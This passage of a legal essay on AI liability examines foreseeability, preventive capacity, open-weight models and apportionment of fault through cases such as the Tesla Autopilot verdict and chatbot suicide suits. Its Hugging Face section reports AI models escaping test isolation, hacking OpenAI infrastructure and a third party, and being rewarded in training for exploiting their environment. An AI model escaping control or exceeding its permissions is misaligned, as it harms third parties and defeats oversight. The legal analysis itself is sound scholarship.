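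*Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025), by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, approaches foreseeability through systems theory. Safety engineers who use this theory treat an accident as a failure of the controls on a whole system of people, organisations and machines. A court taking this approach would focus less on why a model misread one scan than on whether the hospital and its suppliers had any way to catch misreadings.

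The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Selbst was mainly writing about users. A developer or deployer deals with thousands of cases at once and can act on an error rate, for example by retraining the model or withdrawing it for a group of patients on whom it performs badly. Selbst's argument also excuses only those users who could take no useful precaution short of giving up a tool that does more good than harm. It does not excuse the electricity supplier, which could not have known which disconnection order was wrong but could have had a clerk approve all of them.

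Abungu wants courts to change how they treat foreseeability when autonomous agents injure people. In an American negligence case, a judge may consider foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty of care, and a jury may consider it when deciding on breach and "proximate cause" (whether the breach was connected closely enough to the injury for the law to count it). Abungu thinks the decision about duty most urgently needs reform. A claimant who loses on duty generally never reaches a jury.

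He proposes that courts leave the existing law on foreseeability alone where it already favours injured people. Where the existence of a duty depends on the detailed facts, they should adopt a broad rule that an autonomous agent can foreseeably injure someone through misalignment (pursuing something its developer did not intend), malfunction or misuse. They should still examine the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a developer could win if it took reasonable care or if its agent caused harm in an outlandish way.

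Other scholars had already argued for broad descriptions. Abungu cites Gabriel Weil, who would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch, who thinks it enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. What Abungu adds is a reason for resolving the doubt against developers. He argues that AI is opaque because of "abstraction choices": developers prefer designs that perform well to designs that people can interpret, and they give up direct control so that agents can work alone. It would be unfair to let them escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered. (For the claim about developers' choices he cites a later article by Selbst and two co-authors, so Selbst is not simply an opponent.)

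This argument overstates how much choice developers have. Rane notes that even technical researchers usually can't explain a model's decisions, and nobody has shown how to make a fully transparent model as capable as today's best. But a weaker premise is enough to support the conclusion. A developer that can't make a model predictable still chooses what to connect it to, how closely to watch it, and whether to run it.

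A bigger limitation is that Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, and only agents that work with little or no human oversight. The tenant might benefit if she fell ill for lack of insulin, but not if she only had to replace it.

Rane would make more of the argument depend on evidence. She proposes legal presumptions, among them that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. Developers could rebut these by publishing thorough analyses of how a model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of its real uses. A developer would therefore not benefit from failing to examine how its model behaves.

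### Culpable ignorance

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when it results from an earlier failure to find out. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read the journal that reported it. He is doing his best when he treats the baby, so any blame must come from his earlier decision not to read. It is less clear whether he is to blame for the injury or only for the neglected reading, since an equally lazy doctor who never met such a baby would seem to have the same fault without having injured anyone.

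A court awarding compensation can mostly ignore that puzzle, but it does have to avoid rewarding the lazy doctor. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do $20m of harm. A test that would certainly find the fault costs $0.2m, and a repair costs $3m. Without the test, the expected harm is $2m, and repairing the model blindly would cost more than that. With the test, the expected cost is $0.5m, made up of $0.2m for the test and a 10% chance of paying $3m. Testing therefore saves society $1.5m on average. Whether it also saves the developer money depends on the liability rule:

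| The developer pays for harm from | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults it knew about | $0 | $0.5m |
| Faults it knew about or should have found | $2m | $0.5m |
| Any fault (strict liability) | $2m | $0.5m |

A rule that punishes only known risks gives firms a reason not to look for others. In a later article, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell found that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to investigate, whereas under negligence much depends on whether courts also ask what a firm should have found out. The second and third rows of the table match only because the court in the second row knows that the test existed and was worth running. In practice, the developer may be the only party that knows this.

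The same problem continues after release. Reed and colleagues pointed out that some risks appear only when the pieces of a system interact in use. A deployer that keeps no records of what its agent does will often be honestly unaware of these risks. If liability depended on actual knowledge, that deployer would be safer in court than a competitor that monitored its agent but was slow to act on what it saw.

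In the worst cases, courts can use the doctrine of wilful blindness to treat someone who avoided the truth as if they had known it. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Few developers that skip a test will meet both conditions. Most will have been in a hurry or thought the test was somebody else's job, so courts will have to judge them by the ordinary standard of what a reasonable developer would have done.

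### What a developer's own tests prove

Frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and several publish the results along with their own assessments of the risks. These documents are useful to a claimant, but they prove less than they may seem to. A test in which a model breaks into computer systems shows that the developer knew the model could do this, but not that the developer expected it to do so unprompted or knew that the test environment was weak. A general warning about the dangers of AI is even weaker evidence, because a company can issue one every year without learning anything about the model it is now training. An internal alert that a particular model is doing something it shouldn't is much stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see those alerts.

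Using published results in this way could discourage firms from publishing. A developer that tests thoroughly and reports everything gives claimants their best evidence, while a secretive competitor can say it did not know of the risks. Courts can reduce this problem by asking whether the competitor should have known what the careful developer had already made public, at least where the models are similar. California's evidence law also encourages companies to fix problems by barring claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. But this rule does not obviously protect a company's published account of the warnings it missed.

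### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published an account of that kind, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. In July, during internal tests of their cybersecurity skills, several OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wrote that the models were operating "under reduced safeguards".

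California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and set the tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. No other firm in the chain can be blamed, and the dispute is largely about what OpenAI knew and should have known.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* sets out the dates in OpenAI's report. In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack came in July and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint says OpenAI claims it realised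 it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same report, that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The failure to monitor them is harder to excuse because people inside the company had apparently identified the precaution and considered it worthwhile.

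The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible only if the state means that the kind of harm was foreseeable but the details were not. The complaint further alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, which leaves unclear whether the company knew about the signs or only should have known. In a statement quoted by Lecher in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Bonta made the stronger claim that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product".

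Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not negligence, and much of his case is that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. He wants the court to order changes in how the company works, impose civil penalties and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A ruling might therefore do little to clarify what a negligent developer owes a company its agents have attacked.

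In its public answer, OpenAI did not deny that such an attack was foreseeable. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports, its strengthened safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general.

This argument has some merit on fairness, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places where they should not have been. But it may hurt OpenAI on foresight, because if every lab had identified the challenge before July, a reasonable lab would have prepared for it. The argument helps OpenAI more if the labs identified the challenge only afterwards. Common practice is also not a complete defence in negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held that tug owners could be at fault for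 not carrying radios to receive storm warnings, although few owners carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but OpenAI could still argue in court that the attack was unforeseeable. That argument would have some support. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. One of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, was also surprised, according to Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But neither of them was at OpenAI to see the alerts in May and June, and an accident can be foreseeable even if it is the first of its kind.

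The main danger for the state is hindsight. Experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in the 1970s showed that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Two alerts in five weeks look damning in isolation, but would look less so if the monitoring tool raised hundreds of alerts a week and nearly all were harmless. A court would need to know how many alerts there were, what the staff on call could see on 27 June, and what they would have had to give up to stop.

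Much else remains unproven in court. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but cannot vouch for them from its own knowledge. Its most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those incidents came before July and people at OpenAI knew of them at the time, "entirely foreseeable" is hardly an exaggeration. If the company discovered most of them while searching its records afterwards, they are better evidence about its monitoring than about what it knew. The severity of the incidents also matters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office blames OpenAI for the gaps because the company has not answered its detailed questions.

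The origin of the behaviour is also unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, after incidents like this one, whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular rounds of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) and whether it emerged suddenly. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A developer that can see it is rewarding rule-breaking has good reason to expect more of it. If the behaviour appeared without warning in a new model, older test results would have been a poor guide.

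On the public evidence, OpenAI did not need foresight by July to know that its models might reach the internet without permission, because its own staff had seen it happen. An attack on another company was somewhat harder to foresee, but not much harder, since the models were being tested on their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. It would have been no harder to foresee if, as the state alleges, the earlier signs already showed agents misusing third parties' resources. It was probably much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would coordinate in the attack, but stopping the evaluation on 27 June would not have required that prediction.

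### Harm that nobody could foresee

Some harms would surprise even a developer that had run every worthwhile test and acted on every alert. Negligence law leaves those losses with the victim. Strict liability could move them to whoever created the risk, but most existing forms of it do not.

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the owner liable, although he had not personally been careless, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment seems analogous. The same court limited this liability in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). It refused to make a tannery pay for solvent that had seeped from its floor into a public water supply, because a reasonable person at the time of the spills would not have foreseen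 that kind of damage. Britain's Consumer Protection Act similarly gives producers a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have enabled them to discover the defect. Under both rules, an unforeseeable harm may go uncompensated.

One argument for going further is that a developer that must pay even for harms it did not foresee has a reason to look for them early, and no court has to work out which tests it should have run. The developer also has a reason to isolate its agents, limit their permissions and widen access slowly, all of which help against dangers that nobody has thought of. Shavell's point about the amount of activity also applies, because the developer would have a reason to run fewer untried agents.

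Abungu's argument about abstraction choices arguably leads to strict liability too, though he doesn't take it that far. If developers impose unpredictability on other people to improve performance, it is hard to see why they should pay damages only when they were also careless.

Critics answer that nobody can prepare for what they cannot imagine, so strict liability for unforeseeable harm only moves money between parties and adds the cost of a lawsuit. General precautions, such as isolating an agent, partly answer this objection because they can prevent harms nobody imagined. But if such a precaution is clearly worth the cost, a court can already find a developer negligent for not taking it, provided the court describes the risk broadly enough. Strict liability adds most where a court could not tell which precautions were worthwhile, and there may be many such cases with a technology this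 new.

A second difficulty is that unprecedented harms are hard to insure. Insurers base their prices on how often a loss happens and how large it tends to be, and they have neither figure for these harms. They may exclude them from coverage or charge a price that only the largest developers can afford.

Strict liability can also stop projects that are worth having, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $100m to society as a whole, earns its developer $20m after costs, and causes $30m of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $70m overall, but a developer liable for the harm would lose $10m and withdraw the model. A subsidy or a cap on damages could keep it in use, though a cap would leave victims to bear part of the loss.

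Strict liability does not make firms candid either. The victim still has to prove which system caused the harm, so a firm that keeps poor records may escape liability.

The objections are weakest when a developer runs an untried model for its own purposes and the harm falls on a stranger. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and no chance to refuse the risk. Under a strict rule that covered its losses, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost. Nobody would need to decide what the staff on call should have concluded on 27 June, unless the state also wanted to punish OpenAI.

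## Who has the power to prevent the harm

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation when a monitoring tool alerted them on 27 June. Parties that learn of a danger are often less able to prevent the harm. For example, the electricity supplier hears first about wrongful disconnections but cannot retrain the model. We therefore need to define what makes a party able to prevent a harm.

### Four elements of preventive capacity

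A party's preventive capacity is its practical power to make a harm less likely or less severe. It is roughly the expected harm if the party does nothing, minus the expected harm if it does the best it can. This measure excludes the cost of prevention, so a party can have great preventive capacity without being the cheapest cost avoider.

The capacity to prevent harm depends on access, skill, time and authority. Access means being able to reach whatever has to be changed or checked, such as a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), its instructions, its logs or its off switch. Skill is knowing what to change. Time is the interval between the first chance to notice a problem and the harm. Authority is the right to act, granted by law, a contract or an employer.

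A party generally needs all four. Suppose the electricity supplier responds to the tenant's case by requiring a clerk to approve every disconnection. He can open each order, knows how to compare addresses, and may reject any order. But if the agent produces 2,400 orders in an eight-hour shift, he has 12 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, he can check only 240 orders, a tenth of them, and must approve the rest unchecked. The supplier could hire nine more clerks, but it would probably do better to have the agent set aside orders for addresses that closely resemble another customer's, so that the clerk has time to check the risky ones.

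Time was also the problem in a case that *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a large payment. He could easily have refused the deal if he had been awake. The deployer could have given him that chance by making the agent ask before spending money by default.

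Being unable to prevent a harm is a poor excuse for a party that caused its own inability. A company that builds an agent with no way to stop it is like a doctor who doesn't know about a risk because they never read the journal that reported it.

### Where each party can act

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers of human choice, numbered 0 to 4. His layers roughly match the points at which someone can prevent harm:

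| Point of action | Hilbert's layer | Who usually acts | What they can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the objective | 0 | Developer and its investors | What training rewards |
| Training | 1 | Developer | Data, human feedback, what the model refuses to do |
| Release | No separate layer | Developer | Who gets the model, and whether they get a copy or only a connection |
| Integration | 2 | Deployer | Tools, permissions, audience, safeguards, warnings |
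| Instructions | 2 and 3 | Deployer and user | Standing instructions and individual requests |
| Monitoring and shutdown | 4 | Whoever runs the system, and the user | Whether a fault continues once it appears |

The objective a system is trained on can greatly affect the harm it does. Hilbert cites an American algorithm for deciding which patients should get extra care. Its designers had it predict healthcare costs instead of medical need, so the Black patients it selected were sicker than the white ones. The designers could have chosen a better target, while a hospital could hardly have corrected the problem one patient at a time. Choosing the objective gives a developer less control over a large language model, because much of the model's training consists of predicting the next word, which is equally compatible with helpful and dangerous answers. The developer therefore has to prevent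 most harms at later stages of training.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the shape of the die, and so the odds, but not how any one roll lands. Hilbert concludes that unpredictability reduces a developer's responsibility for a particular output without removing its responsibility for the range of likely outputs.

Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific each party's intention was and what it could foresee, so the party he holds most responsible is sometimes not the one best able to prevent the harm. A cloud company that rents computers to a deployer has no specific intention for an agent's output. But if the agent starts attacking strangers at night, the cloud company may be the only party able to cut it off quickly.

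His table also assigns the last layer to users, consumers and operators, although elsewhere he discusses a company's duty to keep monitoring its system. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can compare complaints from thousands of customers and change the model for all of them. A single user sees only a few conversations and can do little except stop using the model.

### Real and nominal control

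A person has real control over a harm if a competent person making an honest effort in the same position would noticeably reduce how often it occurs. If it would occur about as often anyway, the control is nominal. The clerk had real control over a tenth of the orders and nominal control over the rest.

Organisations have a reason to obscure who could have prevented a harm. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that allegedly denied care that doctors had approved. The plaintiffs say the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

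The strength of that defence depends on how free the reviewers were to disagree with the tool. A court would want to know how long they had for each case, how often they departed from the tool's estimate, and what happened to those who departed from it often. A high rate of agreement would not prove much, because even reviewers who were free to disagree would usually agree with an accurate tool. It would be more informative to check whether reviewers corrected the tool when it was plainly wrong.

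An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology argues that laws on human oversight, including the EU's AI Act, require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. This is a little unfair to the AI Act, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But that list does not expressly include time, which the clerk lacked.

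### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) gives the best-known version of the argument that nobody really controls a machine that learns. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control the machine and predict what it will do. But a machine that learns while in use acts on rules that nobody wrote or can fully predict. Matthias concluded that neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to deserve responsibility for some of its actions, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will answer for part of the harm they do.

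Critics reply that people still make the decisions that matter. An essay on AIhub argues that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the human choices in every training run, permission and deployment. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Courts could likewise attribute an agent's conduct to the firms behind it without treating the agent as a legal person. Hilbert thinks the chain of human intention would break only if a system could replace its objective with one not derived from any human input, which no existing system can do.

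California adopted part of this view in AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, the law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system, but defendants may still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

These replies are convincing about duties and compensation, which the law can assign without finding that anyone controlled the particular output. They are less convincing about moral blame when a harm comes only from how several firms' defensible choices interact. Matthias's argument also fits today's language models only loosely. A model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so the developer can test the version customers will receive, though not everything they will do with it.

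The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the system and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure he or she could barely influence. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because the light on their control panel showed only whether the plant had sent the signal to close it. They had the authority to act but no direct reading of the valve's position, and much of the blame fell on them.

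The two problems can occur together, because when nobody can work out who controlled a machine, it is convenient to hold the person standing next to it responsible. Porter and colleagues had this worry about the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash. But the person nearest to an accident may have had real control, as the litigation over Tesla's Autopilot illustrates.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

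McGee had real control over the car. He could have left the phone on the floor, and he was pressing the accelerator himself in an area with a 45 mph limit. He could reach the pedals and the wheel, knew how to drive, and had full authority over the car. He also had enough time to act until he looked away.

Tesla's chances to prevent the crash came earlier. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two design defects that the judge allowed the jury to consider. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where Tesla's own instructions told them not to use it, including on this road. The system also arguably did too little to keep drivers attentive. A driver who ignored its warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that drive.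 An expert for the plaintiffs thought that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla wrote the software that imposed the strikeouts, so it had the access, skill and authority to make them last longer, and it had years to do so.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129m, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6m. It also imposed $200m in punitive damages on Tesla, bringing the company's total to roughly $243m (Reuters, 2025). McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant, so he will not pay his share of the award.

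The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, but that share doesn't measure how much of the harm Tesla could have prevented. Shares of fault must add up to 100 percent, even when more than one party could have prevented the whole accident. McGee could have prevented it by watching the road and, if the plaintiffs' expert was right, Tesla could have prevented it with a longer lockout.

Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash (Tesla, 2025). The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still urging the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the award on appeal (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), so the verdict could still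 be overturned.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving. It says that the missing features (limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane) were not standard at the time. The argument is strongest on braking, since a car that brakes for imaginary hazards may be hit from behind. It is weaker on the other two features, because General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. Also, the Florida statute that the brief quotes tests a design against the technical knowledge of the time, which may be well ahead of what most manufacturers do.

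The plaintiffs answer that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If so, Tesla could have prevented some of his inattention. He still wasn't a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because he could easily have stopped the car.

The people injured in this case were bystanders, which is unusual. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. The same defect can therefore cost a manufacturer a great deal or nothing depending on who was hurt, even though the manufacturer could fix it equally well either way.

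### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone download a copy, run it and alter it. The developer cannot recall those copies or force their owners to install an update. The four elements change hands at release:

| Party | Access | Skill | Time | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer before release | Complete | High | As long as it chooses to wait | Complete |
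| Developer after release | None to other people's copies | Still high | Too late for copies already downloaded | Licence terms that it can seldom enforce |
| Deployer with its own copy | Complete, including the weights | Varies widely | From download until shutdown | Over its own service only |
| Affected person | None | Usually none | Usually none | None |

A developer that has released a model's weights could not have stopped a later misuse, but it chose to give up that power, so we should ask whether the choice was reasonable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model will turn out to make some serious crime much easier. If it does, the crimes will do $400m of damage if nobody can withdraw the model, but $40m if the developer hosts it and can withdraw it within weeks. The expected harm is $20m with open weights and $2m with hosting, so the power to withdraw the model reduces the expected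 harm by $18m.

Open release would still be right if its additional benefits exceeded that amount, which they might. Researchers can study an open model directly, and businesses can run it without sending their data to anyone. Hilbert adds that open models can help people whose legitimate requests a closed model refuses. A developer can offer the model as a hosted service for several months before releasing the weights, to discover some of the dangers while the developer can still respond to them.

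Hilbert would shift responsibility towards deployers and users if the developer gives adequate warnings, and would reduce the developer's share if someone downstream removes the safeguards. This seems right when the modifier is an identifiable business that knows what it is doing. It is too generous to the developer when the modifier is anonymous, because developers know that people will remove safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Before releasing weights, a careful developer should therefore test how dangerous the model is with its refusals removed.

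Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a comparison that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain draw with medieval English animal law. Owners answered for their dogs, while people tolerated foxes and killed wolves, which were dangerous and beyond anyone's control. A low-risk open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is like a fox. The comparison is less helpful for a dangerous open model, because nobody can hunt down every copy of a file. Society has to prevent harm from such a model before its release, when the developer still has all four elements.

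### Component suppliers

In the 1980s, a Texas company called Vitek used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. Courts mostly rejected their claims because Teflon was safe in many other products and Vitek had designed the implant. American law generally holds a component's supplier liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective.

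In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Botero Arcila (2025) draws on this body of law to suggest factors that courts could consider in AI cases. They include the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system operates, whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and its risks, and how involved each party was in the outcome.

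Suppose a firm sells labelled photographs of streets, and a customer uses them to train a delivery robot. The robot runs into a wheelchair because the photographs show hardly any wheelchairs. The supplier had the access, skill and time to add more before the sale, but it had no authority over the robot and may not have known there would be one. The customer had all four elements (access, skill, time and authority) for the robot, and could have found the problem by testing it near wheelchairs. The customer therefore seems the right party to bear the duty. If the supplier had helped to choose photographs for the robot, it would have known their use and had a say in the design, so it would have shared the duty.

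The analogy with Teflon works best for data and open weights, which the supplier no longer controls after release. It works less well for a model that customers reach over the internet. DuPont could not make the Teflon in an implant safer after the surgeon had fitted it, but a developer that hosts its model can change it overnight or suspend a customer. Contracts and customers' privacy may limit what the developer is allowed to look at, even though it still has access. Even so, the customer's choice of how to use the product excuses the developer less than it excused DuPont.

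### Chatbots, children and misuse

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of Character Technologies' companion chatbots, killed himself. Hilbert reports that Google, which did not run the service, remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. In 2025, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, which allowed much of the case to proceed. The parties reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide who was at fault.

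Character Technologies both developed and deployed the chatbot. It had access to the model, the character's instructions and the conversations, and it had the authority to change them or shut the chatbot down. It also had far more technical skill than its customers, and the conversations went on for months, which gave it time to intervene. The boy could close the app, but a distressed 14-year-old who has come to depend on a chatbot is a poor judge of when to do so. A parent has authority over a child but may be unable to see the conversations or may not know they are happening. Google's ability to prevent the harm is less clear because it depended on how closely Google was involved in the product.

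OpenAI has relied on misuse as a defence in a similar case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and pointed to terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents' complaint alleged OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

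A ban on unsupervised minors does little to prevent harm if the company doesn't check ages or act on signs that a user is a child. Misuse is a better defence when a user deliberately defeats a reasonable safeguard, and Hilbert would have courts ask whether the user did so. But the repeated flags, if the allegation is true, suggest that OpenAI had access to the warning signs and time to respond. The remaining dispute would be about skill, or whether OpenAI could tell which users were in real danger and what would help them.

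It is hard for a company to identify which users are in a mental health crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million users to get 630,000 people a week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 567,000 people correctly and 9 million wrongly, so about one flag in 17 would be right. Calling the police on everyone flagged would be absurd. But showing them a helpline number or ending a romantic role-play would do little harm to people flagged by mistake, so a company can reasonably take those steps on weak evidence.

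When an adult uses a chatbot to hurt other people, the user can easily prevent the harm and the victim cannot. DT Next's *Product liability* mentions a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, who claims that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The company's power to prevent such harm depends partly on what it chose to look for. Hilbert gives the example of a chatbot that receives a prompt about a school shooting and then searches for a map of a particular school and for nearby gun shops. Each search may look harmless on its own. If the deployer designed the chatbot to forget earlier messages, it gave up its best chance of seeing the danger, and Hilbert would shift responsibility towards it and away from the model's developer. A deployer may have good reason to keep less of what users say, since most of them are entitled to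 privacy, but it should then have some other safeguard against the few who are planning an attack.

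## Dividing the loss when several parties are at fault

Often, several parties could have prevented the same harm. In the electricity case, the developer, the deployer and the supplier could each have prevented the wrongful disconnection. Because each can blame the other two, the tenant may end up with no compensation.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

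A common excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if we accept this from one person, we may have to accept it from everyone, and then nobody is responsible. Suppose the model confuses the two flats and the supplier's records also name the wrong flat. Either error alone would have cut off the tenant, so each firm can truthfully say that its own error made no difference. Thompson counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present, the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, both errors caused the harm.

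Thompson accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because each person's mistake may be small compared with the disaster. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch for flaws in how an organisation works and get them corrected. If they neglect that job, it is clear who is to blame. They need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. In an AI supply chain, many flaws lie between firms, so no single firm can appoint someone to oversee them all.

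### Three ways to divide $1m

A court also has to decide who pays for harm that has already happened. Suppose an AI system causes an indivisible loss of $1m to someone who did nothing wrong. The jury finds the developer 30% at fault, the deployer 50% and the user 20%.

Under joint and several liability, she can recover the whole $1m from any one of them. If the developer pays it, the developer can usually claim $500,000 from the deployer and $200,000 from the user. Under proportionate liability, she has to collect each party's share separately. Under a threshold rule, a party is jointly liable only if its fault reaches a certain level, often 50% or 51% in American states. Below that level, it pays only its own share.

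If all three can pay, she recovers $1m under every rule, and the developer, deployer and user end up paying $300,000, $500,000 and $200,000. The results differ if the deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing:

| Rule | Affected person recovers | Developer pays | User pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several, with the deployer's share divided between the others | $1m | $600,000 | $400,000 |
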